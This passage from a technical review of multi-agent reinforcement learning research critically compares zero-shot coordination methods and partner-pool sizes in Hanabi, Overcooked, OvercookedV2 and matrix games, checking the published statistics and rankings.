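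Hui and colleagues tested only one of these explanations, and only indirectly. They found that MEP coordinated about equally well with the 40 agents whether it used a shared network or separate networks, but they tested this in the two-player game. They did not train the pool of 15 for longer, adjust α to the pool size or add seeds. They suggest that each algorithm has its own best population size, which they leave to later work. With the 40 agents, however, all three methods did best at the same size, eight.

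### The limited-memory comparison

The paper reports its largest advantage for ScaPT in a comparison that limited every method to the memory of a small research server, with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory. Under that limit, the original designs of TrajeDi and MEP, which keep a separate replay buffer for each partner, could fit only one partner in five-player Hanabi.

| | TrajeDi, one partner | MEP, one partner | ScaPT |
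|---|---|---|---|
| Same-method cross-play | 4.17 ± 1.34 | 5.13 ± 2.11 | 11.07 ± 1.65 |
| With the 40 agents | 4.22 ± 1.47 | 6.69 ± 1.62 | 11.39 ± 1.60 |

ScaPT's two scores come from different pools, the 11.07 from a pool of five partners and the 11.39 from a pool of eight. The paper reports using both sizes, and the choice makes little difference, since the pool of five scored 11.35 with the 40 agents.

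It matters much more that the other methods had only one partner. TrajeDi works by making partners differ from one another, which is impossible with only one. When MEP had eight partners on the shared network, it scored 10.48 with the 40 agents, and ScaPT's lead fell from 4.7 points to 0.9. The comparison therefore shows that ScaPT's shared network saves a lot of memory, but it gives very little evidence on whether ScaPT's way of making partners differ is better than MEP's.

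The errors for MEP may also include a copying mistake. With one partner they are 2.11 and 1.62, identical to the errors with two partners, although the averages differ.

The memory limit applies to methods that train all their partners at once. With FCP, an experimenter can train the partners one after another and keep only the finished networks, which takes longer but needs far less memory.

### Matrix games

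Hui and colleagues also varied pool size in a much simpler setting. One player chooses a row of a table while the other chooses a column, and they share the reward in that cell. The game then ends, so neither player can adjust to the other. The tables had 10, 30, 50 or 100 rows and columns, and the pools ranged from two partners to 30 in the larger games.

In the ten-by-ten table, each row has a payoff of 1 in one column, and a few neighbouring cells have a payoff of 0.02. One column has a payoff of 1 in two rows, which makes it the safest choice with a stranger. If partners were spread evenly over the rows, that column would average 0.2, while any other would average about 0.1 at most. A player who has practised with only two partners is unlikely to discover this, so a larger pool can help here by showing which choice works with the most partners.

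The larger tables consist of shifted copies of this one along the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. Each copy has its own safe column, so two players who have each found a safe column may still be in different copies and earn nothing.

All the methods did worse as the tables grew if the pool size stayed fixed. With two partners in the 50-row game, they scored well with copies of themselves, but their cross-play scores dropped sharply. ScaPT's dropped less than the others'. Adding partners raised ScaPT's cross-play score markedly, but the other population methods, MEP and TrajeDi, still did poorly in cross-play even with 30 partners.

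The paper presents these results only as charts and doesn't explain why larger populations didn't help MEP and TrajeDi in the matrix game but raised their scores by several points in Hanabi. One possible reason is that a Hanabi player can use early moves to work out a partner's conventions, so training with a varied pool is useful even if it doesn't identify a single safe choice. In the matrix game, two ego agents succeed only if their separate training runs lead them to compatible choices, which a more varied pool doesn't guarantee.

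### Off-belief learning and the two meanings of a stranger

In two-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues also compared the population methods, each using five partners, to methods that use no pool. Off-belief learning, one of the methods without a pool, produced the most striking result.

| Method | Same-method cross-play | With the 40 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 ± 0.49 | 7.68 ± 0.39 |
| Other-play | 14.94 ± 0.67 | 13.48 ± 0.19 |
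| Off-belief learning | 23.80 ± 0.03 | 3.80 ± 0.07 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 ± 2.47 | 14.13 ± 3.20 |
| MEP | 20.09 ± 0.69 | 15.64 ± 3.02 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 ± 0.40 | 15.95 ± 3.05 |

Off-belief learning scored nearly perfectly with agents trained the same way, but when paired with the 40 other agents, it scored lower than plain self-play did. ScaPT scored highest with those 40 agents, but its lead over MEP is only a tenth the size of the error.

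*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed to stop agents from inventing private conventions. If a partner points out a green card, the player knows that the card is green, but would need a convention to infer that it is also safe to play. At the first level of off-belief learning, the agent interprets all earlier moves as if a random player had made them, so it takes only the literal content from each hint. It still assumes that both players will play well from then on, so it learns to give useful hints.

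The second-level agent interprets earlier moves as if a first-level agent had made them, and each later level does the same with the level below it. Conventions return one level at a time, always from the same starting point. In theory, each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should produce the same agent. The fourth-level agent scored 24.10 when paired with itself and 23.76 when paired with agents from other runs.

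The 40 test agents learned by self-play, and their hints carry whatever meanings arose in training, so an agent trained with off-belief learning will often misread them. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) independently found that off-belief agents played well with each other but badly with agents trained by two of the same four self-play methods, and needed millions of further interactions to adapt to them.

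Plain self-play did better with the 40 agents than with its own separately trained copies, though the reason is less clear. Some of the 40 are easier to play with than others, whatever method they are paired with. The 40 also come from the same broad family as the self-play baseline, so a few may have learned similar conventions.

Off-belief learning does much better with other kinds of unfamiliar partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built two human proxies for the two-player game from 101,096 games on a Hanabi website, then refined them through self-play while keeping their play close to human play. The table lists the fourth-level agent's scores with these proxies and with three bots from the original paper, followed by its result with the 40 self-play agents.

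| Test partners | Off-belief learning's score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that prefers colour hints | 21.78 | Hu and colleagues |
| Human proxies | 21.04 | Dizdarević and colleagues |
| Bot that imitates human players | 16.76 | Hu and colleagues |
| Bot that prefers rank hints | 14.46 | Hu and colleagues |
| 40 self-play agents | 3.80 | Hui and colleagues |

With the human proxies, off-belief learning, which uses no partner pool, beat every other method that Dizdarević and colleagues tested under the same rules. Those methods included an FCP agent trained with a pool of 144 policies (36 seeds with four checkpoints each), far larger than any ScaPT pool. The FCP agent scored 14.01, better than self-play at 10.16 but about the same as other-play at 13.91. The researchers trained only one FCP agent, so the result doesn't show how much the pool's size helped.

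Hui and colleagues conclude from the score of 3.80 that off-belief learning lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability. That follows if zero-shot coordination means playing well with any unfamiliar agent. Hu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which all designers adopt the same training method and try to maximise the score between agents from independent runs of it. Same-method cross-play is the relevant test for that goal, and 23.80 is an excellent result. The 40 self-play agents fall outside this definition because they were trained with a different method.

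Same-method cross-play still simplifies that situation, because all the runs use the same code, whereas real designers would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by training 22 versions of other-play on Yokai, another cooperative card game. The versions differed in technical details, and the researchers kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, and agents from the same version scored 4.89. The study didn't include off-belief learning.

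Off-belief learning has a narrow goal, but Hu and colleagues also present it as an advance in playing with people and with unfamiliar agents in general. The 40 self-play agents are a fair test of the claim about unfamiliar agents. Off-belief learning also no longer has the best same-method score in two-player Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues exceeded it with ordinary self-play by giving agents a larger reward for varying their actions during training.

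## Method rankings under different test partners

In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning ranked first of six methods when paired with agents trained the same way and last when paired with 40 self-play agents. Changing the test partners also changes the rankings in Overcooked. Some of these reversals are well supported, but in others the differences between methods are smaller than the spread between training runs.

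### People and artificial partners

Wang and colleagues tested their benchmark, ZSC-Eval, by comparing its rankings with those people produced. They recruited 152 participants through a university platform and kept valid data from 145, of whom 70 had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each participant played one game of about a minute with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The order of agents and kitchens was random, and participants could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats.

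The main comparison ranks five of the seven methods when paired with people and with three sets of artificial partners: human proxies, self-play agents, and the benchmark's own partners, which have built-in preferences. The p-values are calculated from the ranks.

| Kitchen | Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
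| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

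The largest reversal is in Counter Circuit, where HSP came first with people and fourth with self-play agents, while COLE came fourth with people and first with self-play agents. A researcher who tested only with self-play agents would have recommended COLE, which did worse with people than every method except self-play.

The correlations are Spearman's, which compare two rankings. For five methods, the correlation is 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. In Counter Circuit, HSP and COLE each move three places when the test partners change from people to self-play agents, so S is 9 + 9 = 18 and the correlation is 0.10.

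With only five methods, a high correlation is weak evidence. Five methods can finish in 120 different orders. One matches the order found with human partners exactly, and four differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.90. A random order would reach 0.90 or more 5 times in 120. A two-sided test also counts equally strong disagreement, so the p-value is 10 in 120, or about 0.08. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal gets below the usual threshold of 0.05.

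Self-play also inflates every correlation, because it finished last in all eight rows. It was already known to do poorly with unfamiliar partners, so the harder question is how the other four methods compare. Among those four, the correlations fall to 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40 in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit they are 1.00, 0.20 and −0.80, so testing with self-play agents ranks the four methods in nearly the opposite order to testing with people. Without self-play, even the correlation of 1.00 has a p-value of 0.08.

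Wang and colleagues conclude that the ZSC-Eval partners give the results closest to those with people. But in Coordination Ring, the methods ranked in the same order with human proxies as with ZSC-Eval partners, so the advantage over proxies comes from Counter Circuit. In that layout, MEP ranked first and HSP third with the proxies, while HSP ranked first and MEP third with people. A plausible reason is that proxies play unusually badly in Counter Circuit, as Carroll and colleagues found when they built theirs.

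Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Two neighbouring methods might differ by several soups per game or by almost nothing, and swapping them changes the ranking equally in either case. Participants also ranked the agents, and their rankings broadly agreed with the scores.

### HSP and the partners it resembles

HSP has the best overall record in ZSC-Eval. Wang and colleagues ranked all seven methods by BR-Prox in 27 settings, covering nine kitchens at three pool sizes each. The table shows their percentages converted to counts and average ranks.

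| Method | First places out of 27 | Average place |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 13 (48%) | 2.0 |
| MEP | 8 | 2.4 |
| FCP | 1 | 3.9 |
| TrajeDi | 2 | 3.9 |
| COLE | 2 | 4.6 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 1 | 4.6 |
| Self-play | 0 | 6.5 |

Some of HSP's lead may come from how the benchmark makes test partners, since it gives them private rewards much as HSP does for its training partners. The same objection applied to FCP when Strouse and colleagues tested it with new self-play agents. Wang and colleagues also built ZSC-Eval on HSP's published code and kept most of its training settings, which may suit HSP better than its rivals.

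The results with people at least partly count against the objection. Neither procedure generated the human partners, so HSP's first place with them in Counter Circuit can't be due to resemblance to the test partners.

In ZSC-Eval, the HSP ego agent trains with a mixture of preference-driven partners and MEP partners, so the preference-driven partners are the main difference between HSP and MEP. People and the benchmark both ranked MEP first and HSP lower in Coordination Ring, and HSP first and MEP third in Counter Circuit, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't simply favour HSP. The benchmark ranked HSP higher than people did only in Coordination Ring, where both the benchmark and the human proxies placed HSP above FCP.

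Seven kitchens had no human test, including all three with several recipes, where methods differed most. The 27 settings also overlap heavily, since each kitchen appears three times and two of the seven methods have no partner pool to vary. HSP's 13 first places may therefore come from only five or six kitchens.

The test partners in football also had private rewards, this time for passing, catching and shooting. On BR-Prox, TrajeDi scored 0.81, HSP 0.80, FCP and MEP 0.78 each, and COLE 0.75, with confidence intervals about 0.15 wide. This is a second game in which HSP had no visible advantage with the kind of partners it trains with, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a small one.

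### COLE and a changing group of experts

Artificial test partners are often agents trained with other methods, so changing one method can change the scores of all the others. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the conference paper that introduced COLE, gives an example.

The comparison includes two settings of COLE. In the 0:4 setting, the agent trains only with partners from its growing pool, mostly those that are hard to cooperate with. In the 1:3 setting, it plays a quarter of its training games with a copy of itself. Each of the two test groups has five expert agents, one from each of four baselines (self-play, population play, FCP and MEP) and one of the two COLE agents. An agent's score is its average reward with the other four members of its group. Each table cell gives the score in the group with COLE 0:4, followed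 by the score in the group with COLE 1:3.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Population play | FCP | MEP | COLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 153.00 → 165.67 | 198.50 → 209.83 | 199.83 → 207.17 | 178.83 → 196.83 | 169.76 → 212.80 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.17 → 108.17 | 164.83 → 161.50 | 175.50 → 172.17 | 179.83 → 179.83 | 182.80 → 178.80 |
| Coordination Ring | 132.00 → 133.33 | 106.83 → 158.83 | 142.67 → 144.00 | 130.67 → 124.67 | 118.08 → 166.32 |
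| Forced Coordination | 58.33 → 61.50 | 61.33 → 70.33 | 50.50 → 62.33 | 79.33 → 38.00 | 46.40 → 86.40 |
| Counter Circuit | 44.17 → 65.67 | 48.33 → 64.00 | 60.33 → 46.50 | 21.33 → 76.67 | 90.72 → 105.84 |

In Cramped Room, COLE 0:4 scored 169.76, below FCP's 199.83, while COLE 1:3 scored 212.80, above FCP's 207.17. FCP's score rose by 7.34 without retraining. One of its four test partners was the COLE agent, which changed from COLE 0:4 to COLE 1:3. If FCP's scores with the other three partners stayed the same, its score with the COLE partner rose by about 29 points, four times the rise in its average.

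The same reasoning gives a check on the whole table. Partners share their score, so whatever a baseline gains from the new COLE agent, that COLE agent gains too. If nothing else changed, the rises in the four baseline averages should add up to the rise in COLE's average. They nearly do in three kitchens:

- Cramped Room: the baselines gain 49 in total and COLE gains 43.
- Coordination Ring: both gain about 48.
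- Asymmetric Advantages: the baselines lose 7 in total and COLE loses 4.

In the other two kitchens, the figures don't match. In Forced Coordination, the baselines lose 17 while COLE gains 40, and in Counter Circuit, the baselines gain 79 while COLE gains 15. Something besides the COLE agent must have changed, perhaps which cook started on which side, or just chance. The number of games also seems to differ between columns. Each soup earns 20 points, and the published decimals fit averages over 120 games for each baseline but 250 for COLE.

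The baselines also change rank most in these two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, MEP falls from first of the five to last, and in Counter Circuit it rises from last to second. Swapping the COLE agent can't fully account for either change, and the table has no error margins, so it is safer not to draw strong conclusions from the order of the baselines there.

Small differences are hard to interpret in the other kitchens as well. Li and colleagues say COLE 0:4's four-point lead over COLE 1:3 in Asymmetric Advantages is within the margin of error. They say COLE 1:3 is significantly better than the baselines in the other four kitchens, but it leads population play by only three points in Cramped Room.

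The difference between the two COLE settings is much larger, at 43 points in Cramped Room and 48 in Coordination Ring. To explain it, Li and colleagues examined a game between COLE 0:4 and the population play agent. Both cooks tried to handle the plate and blocked each other for about 11 seconds of a one-minute game, then took another 7 seconds to recover. This didn't happen with COLE 1:3. It is one example, but it fits the idea that an agent trained mostly with difficult partners gets too little practice with competent ones. Practice with copies of itself may also help explain COLE's first place with self-play agents in ZSC-Eval.

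COLE 0:4 compared much better with the baselines when its partner was a human proxy than when its partner was an expert. With the proxy, the COLE agents beat every baseline in all five kitchens, and 0:4 outscored 1:3 in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. With experts, 0:4 finished below at least three baselines in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, a weakness that a study using only the proxy could have missed.

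### Two opposite results for COLE

COLE ranked differently in the two studies even when the test partners were similar. In ZSC-Eval, it came fourth of five methods with human proxies in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, ahead of only self-play. Li and colleagues found that it outperformed FCP and MEP with a proxy in the same two kitchens.

The human studies disagree too. In their longer follow-up paper, Li and colleagues report that their 130 participants generally preferred COLE to the baselines. Participants judged how fluently the agents cooperated, how well they understood the agents and which one they preferred. But each participant compared COLE with only one other agent, chosen at random, over five kitchens. In ZSC-Eval, each person played with all seven agents, and COLE's scores with people ranked fourth of five. Wang and colleagues based their experiment platform on Li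 and colleagues' platform, so the software is unlikely to explain the difference.

The agents also differed in ways that might have affected the rankings. The original COLE identifies partners that are hard to work with using a calculation based on the Shapley value, a method for dividing credit among members of a group. Wang and colleagues replaced this with a simpler ranking by reward because the original took too long. The baselines also changed. Li and colleagues trained MEP with a pool of five partners in their first paper, whereas Wang and colleagues used 12 to 36. If these changes weakened COLE or strengthened its rivals, COLE would rank lower regardless of the test partners.

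### Partners that do part of the job

The test partners in both studies can at least try to make soup alone. Teiletche and colleagues instead wrote four scripted partners for Overcooked, each of which does only certain jobs:

- "Fill only" fetches onions and puts them in the pot.
- "Fill & Start" also starts the cooking, but never serves.
- "Fetch & Serve" fetches a dish and delivers soup.
- "Wait & Serve" waits at the pot until the soup is ready, then serves it.

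An ego agent must do whatever its partner leaves undone. The kitchen is not one of the five classic layouts, and cooks earn points for each completed step as well as for delivering soup, so the scores aren't comparable with those in other studies.

The paper's own method, PopGen, prompts a large language model to describe different ways to play and then write a program for each. A second model suggests corrections after trial games. The ego agent then trains with four of these programs.

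For their "self-play" baseline, Teiletche and colleagues trained four self-play partners with different seeds, then trained an ego agent with the final copies, rather than using a single self-play agent. Their FCP baseline adds earlier checkpoints of the same partners, for a pool of 12. Comparing the two baselines is therefore a smaller version of a test by Strouse and colleagues, who removed the weaker partners from the FCP pool and found that the score with a human proxy fell by more than half.

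The order is reversed here. The table shows average rewards, with the standard deviation over five runs. The second column shows each ego agent's score with its own training partners.

| Method | With the four scripted partners | With its own training partners |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 120.9 ± 59.3 | 211.7 ± 122.1 |
| CoMeDi | 86.3 ± 31.5 | 313.0 ± 75.0 |
| Self-play pool | 63.4 ± 65.4 | 133.8 ± 151.4 |
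| FCP | 40.5 ± 52.2 | 157.3 ± 134.2 |
| MEP | 33.8 ± 37.7 | 126.1 ± 104.2 |

With scripted partners, the self-play pool scored 63 and FCP 41. With training partners, FCP led by 157 to 134.

These averages don't establish a reversal. With five runs each, the self-play pool's lead of 23 points has a standard error of about 37, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −65 to 110. FCP's lead with training partners is also about 23 points, with a standard error of about 90. Chance could easily have produced either difference. FCP uses the same self-play runs as the other baseline, so comparing them run by run might be more precise. The training scores also aren't directly comparable, because each method had its own partners and FCP's included weak ones.

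In three of the table's five rows, at least one standard deviation is close to or larger than its mean. Rewards in this game are rarely negative, so this spread suggests that a few runs did very well and others scored almost nothing, in which case the mean describes few of the agents.

Scores with each scripted partner show where the self-play pool's lead came from.

| Scripted partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play pool | FCP | MEP |
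|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill only | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Fill & Start | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Fetch & Serve | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait & Serve | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The self-play pool and FCP did equally badly with three of the partners. The difference between them comes entirely from Fill & Start, where the standard errors are 117 for the self-play pool and 93 for FCP.

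The zeros are more reliable than the ranking, since they occurred in all five runs. The self-play and FCP agents never put an onion in a pot with any of the scripted partners, so they couldn't make soup with a partner that only serves. They had learned to leave the onions to their training partners. When Teiletche and colleagues paired each of the 20 self-play partners with itself, about 80% of the steps the partners completed were fetching onions or loading them into pots. The checkpoints in the FCP pool came from the same partners, so they differed in skill but shared the habit of handling the onions.

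None of those 20 pairs delivered a noticeable number of soups either, so the partners in these pools were far from expert. Teiletche and colleagues trained the ego agents in Overcooked for 4 million steps, compared with 50 to 100 million for most of the methods in ZSC-Eval. FCP also had only four seeds, compared with Strouse and colleagues' standard 32. The result is good evidence that a small, briefly trained FCP pool can leave out whole jobs, but it is little evidence about FCP as Strouse and colleagues used it.

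PopGen's lead over some of the other methods is also uncertain. Its 87-point lead over MEP is more than chance would readily produce, its 80-point lead over FCP is borderline, and its leads of 58 over the self-play pool and 35 over CoMeDi could be due to chance. CoMeDi scored more than twice as much as PopGen with both serving partners, while PopGen scored more with the two partners that load pots. CoMeDi would have ranked first in a test with only the serving partners and last in a test with only the loading partners.

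### The other three games

Teiletche and colleagues ran the same comparison in three other games. In Point-Mass Rendezvous, two agents score 2 points if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. In Level-Based Foraging, they collect food, some of which takes both of them to lift. In Predator-Prey, they can catch rabbits alone for 0.5 points or stags together for 2. Each game had four scripted test partners. The table gives the average score with those partners and, in brackets, with training partners.

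| Method | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 ± 0.56 (1.64) | 0.87 ± 0.07 (0.94) | 1.59 ± 0.08 (1.71) |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 ± 0.39 (1.51) | 0.59 ± 0.09 (0.48) | 1.02 ± 0.13 (0.88) |
| MEP | 1.45 ± 0.46 (1.32) | 0.72 ± 0.14 (0.65) | 1.30 ± 0.17 (1.31) |
| Self-play pool | 1.01 ± 0.25 (1.60) | 0.81 ± 0.04 (0.78) | 1.21 ± 0.12 (1.36) |
| FCP | 0.93 ± 0.31 (1.68) | 0.80 ± 0.03 (0.80) | 1.27 ± 0.09 (1.31) |

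The reversal is better supported in Rendezvous. FCP scored highest of the five methods with its training partners and lowest with the scripted ones. Its first place is uncertain because three other methods scored within 0.2 of it. But its score fell from 1.68 to 0.93, a drop of about four times the standard error, and with the scripted partners it trailed CoMeDi by nearly three standard errors.

The cause is a lack of coverage, much as in the idealised game of conventions. Each self-play partner settled mainly on one landmark, and a pool of four partners covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. If each partner picked a landmark at random, the expected number covered would be 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 2.7. In one run, all four partners preferred the same landmark. FCP's checkpoints couldn't add a landmark that the four seeds had missed. In every run, the FCP agent scored zero with at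 least one scripted partner.

The methods differ less in Foraging and Predator-Prey, and their ranking hardly depends on whether the partners are new. CoMeDi came last in both games with both kinds of partner, although it came second with scripted partners in Rendezvous and Overcooked. Its search for incompatible partners may help most in games where mismatched agents get no reward. The partner pool may not be the only reason for its change in rank, because its ego agent also learns differently, partly by imitating its training partners.

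PopGen had the highest average with the scripted partners in all four games. It also scored highest with 14 of the 16 individual partners, including two ties. Its lead is clear in Predator-Prey, where it beat MEP by more than three standard errors. In Rendezvous, the error bars of PopGen and CoMeDi overlap, as Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge. In Foraging, PopGen led the self-play pool by 0.06, which is less than two standard errors, though they describe its lead in that game as clear.

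The choice of test partners may favour PopGen, just as ZSC-Eval's choice may favour HSP. PopGen trains its ego agent with scripted programs that follow a recognisable role, and the test partners are also scripted programs with recognisable roles. Teiletche and colleagues wrote the test partners without a language model and never showed them to the models that generated the training partners. This prevents copying, but the training and test partners could still be broadly similar.

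In another experiment, Teiletche and colleagues turned one set of written descriptions into two kinds of partner: programs, and neural networks trained with rewards that a language model had written. Ego agents trained with the programs scored higher with the scripted test partners in all four games. Teiletche and colleagues attribute this to the programs following their descriptions more faithfully. The language model that wrote the programs judged that they followed their descriptions in 66% of trial games, against 43% for the networks. But the programs may also behave more like the scripted test partners. Testing both kinds of ego agent with new neural-network partners would help to separate the two explanations. Teiletche and colleagues did not test with people either, and say that a human study is still necessary.

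## Kitchen layouts and what they test

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents with different seeds in each classic kitchen and paired them with one another. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, these mixed pairs scored as well as agents paired with their own copies. In the other three kitchens, they scored about one-third to two-thirds lower. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of that loss to unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions, and conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. Most experiments on partner pools used the classic kitchens.

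### Unfamiliar states

A state is everything about the game at one moment, including where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. Two cooks can follow compatible plans and still fail because one leaves a plate on a counter where the other has never seen one.

Gessler and colleagues isolate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Bob sees only which light bulb comes on and must name the animal. Button number a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so an even bulb always means a cat. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Bob needs no convention, because the rule is the same whichever button Alice prefers. But when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped partners, the new pairs failed because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained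 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

In this game, plotting Bob's score against the size of his training pool would give a misleading curve. Suppose there are ten buttons and each Alice in the pool settles on one at random. Bob knows the bulbs for the buttons his pool uses and guesses the rest, which earns nothing on average. His expected score rises from 4.1 points with five Alices to 8.8 with twenty, as it does in the idealised game with ten conventions, even though this game requires no convention. Training with a single Alice who presses at random would give Bob a higher score than any of these pools.

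### State augmentation in the classic kitchens

To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten more agents by a method they call state augmentation. Before each of ten training rounds, the agents played one another, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained only with a copy of itself, but every game began from a randomly chosen saved state. An agent might start, for example, with its partner in front of the pot and onions scattered along the counters. Each agent trained for 10 million timesteps in total, the same as in ordinary self-play.

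The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation for strangers.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, with strangers | Augmented, with own copy | Augmented, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 ± 2 | 259 | 255 ± 6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 ± 1 | 277 | 276 ± 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 ± 72 | 269 | 198 ± 50 |
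| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 ± 70 | 200 | 193 ± 21 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 ± 57 | 184 | 140 ± 38 |

The score with unfamiliar partners roughly doubled in Coordination Ring and more than doubled in Counter Circuit. Some pairs of ordinary agents had failed completely, but no pair of augmented agents did. In Forced Coordination, the drop in score with unfamiliar partners almost disappeared.

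Augmentation shrank the gap between copies and strangers from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring, leaving 60% of it, and left 42% in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that augmentation nearly closes the gap in all the layouts. Some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring may reflect differences in skill, because only some augmented agents found a faster strategy worth about 300 points. Clashing conventions could account for the rest, since cooks can go round the ring in either direction.

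The test also favours augmentation. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested with each other, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners create. Starting from a shared set of states may also have made the agents play more alike, even though they never trained together. A stricter test would use an eleventh agent as a partner, one whose games supplied none of the states.

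The claim that Overcooked is unsuitable applies to zero-shot coordination in the narrow sense, where unfamiliar partners are separate runs of the same training method. Gessler and colleagues accept that Overcooked has been a challenging test with partners who vary more in skill and strategy. They saw this when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published. Even in Cramped Room, leaving plates on several counters could confuse an agent. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. A two-point gap between self-play agents in that kitchen is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will cope with people.

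### What a larger pool adds

Adding a partner to the training pool may introduce a new convention, but it also introduces new states, even if the partner follows the same convention as the others. If scores rise with pool size, an experimenter can't tell which of the two helped.

An early checkpoint in an FCP pool probably adds no new convention, but it wanders, gets in the way and leaves things in odd places, so an agent training with it gets practice in unfamiliar states. That practice could explain much of the gain that Strouse and colleagues got from including checkpoints.

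It may also explain why methods score alike on Asymmetric Advantages in ZSC-Eval, since agents there do as well with strangers as with copies of themselves even without training with a pool of partners. Forced Coordination is harder to explain. Methods also scored alike there in ZSC-Eval, but Gessler and colleagues found that ordinary self-play agents lost 61 points with strangers. The two studies used different test partners, and a cook with a strong preference may limit what any teammate can achieve.

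To separate the two effects, one could train an agent in self-play, starting its games from states recorded while members of a partner pool played one another, without ever pairing it with those partners. If it did as well as an agent trained with the pool, the pool would be useful because of the states it provides. Gessler and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they compared state augmentation only with ordinary self-play in the classic kitchens, not with FCP. Their method also uses a population of ten agents to generate the states.

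### Hidden recipes and shared signals

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, to make cooks depend on one another's information. In their experiments, each cook sees only two squares in every direction. The game picks a recipe at random, picks again after each correct delivery, and shows it on an indicator that a cook must be near to read. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook could ignore its partner and deliver the two possible recipes in turn.

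Cooks can signal by placing an ingredient on a counter where the partner will see it, but the meaning of that signal is a private convention. The researchers designed three kinds of kitchen that offer different ways around this, each in a simple and a larger version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the recipe can press a button that displays it to the partner, for a small cost.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They have to try out signals and settle on a meaning during the game.
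- In Demo Cook, there is neither. The cook who knows the recipe can show it only by putting the right ingredient in a pot.

The next table gives agents' average scores with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, with ten seeds for each. For comparison, the second column shows augmented agents' scores with copies of themselves.

| Kitchen | Augmented, own copy | Self-play, strangers | Augmented, strangers | Other-play, strangers | FCP, strangers |
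|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 156 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 165 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 161 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 137 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 170 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 192 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

The augmented agents' scores with copies of themselves show that they had learned to cook, but they lost points with strangers in four of the six kitchens. Having seen a state before doesn't help an agent that misreads what an onion on the counter means. Augmentation made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where agents can tell the recipe from the contents of the pot and need no private signal.

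FCP scored highest with unfamiliar partners in four kitchens and lowest in the two Demo Cook kitchens. Its lead is small in absolute terms. An average of 6 is less than a third of one correct dish per game, and an agent that delivered nothing would score 0. FCP agents may mostly have learned to avoid wrong deliveries, since they scored only 22 to 95 with copies of themselves.

The FCP pools contained eight agents with three checkpoints each. Gessler and colleagues suggest that larger pools could help, but they did not vary pool size. These kitchens would be a good place to test this, because a gain here would be harder to explain by exposure to more states alone than a gain in the classic kitchens. An agent would need to encounter many signalling systems to learn how to work out a new one.

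### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

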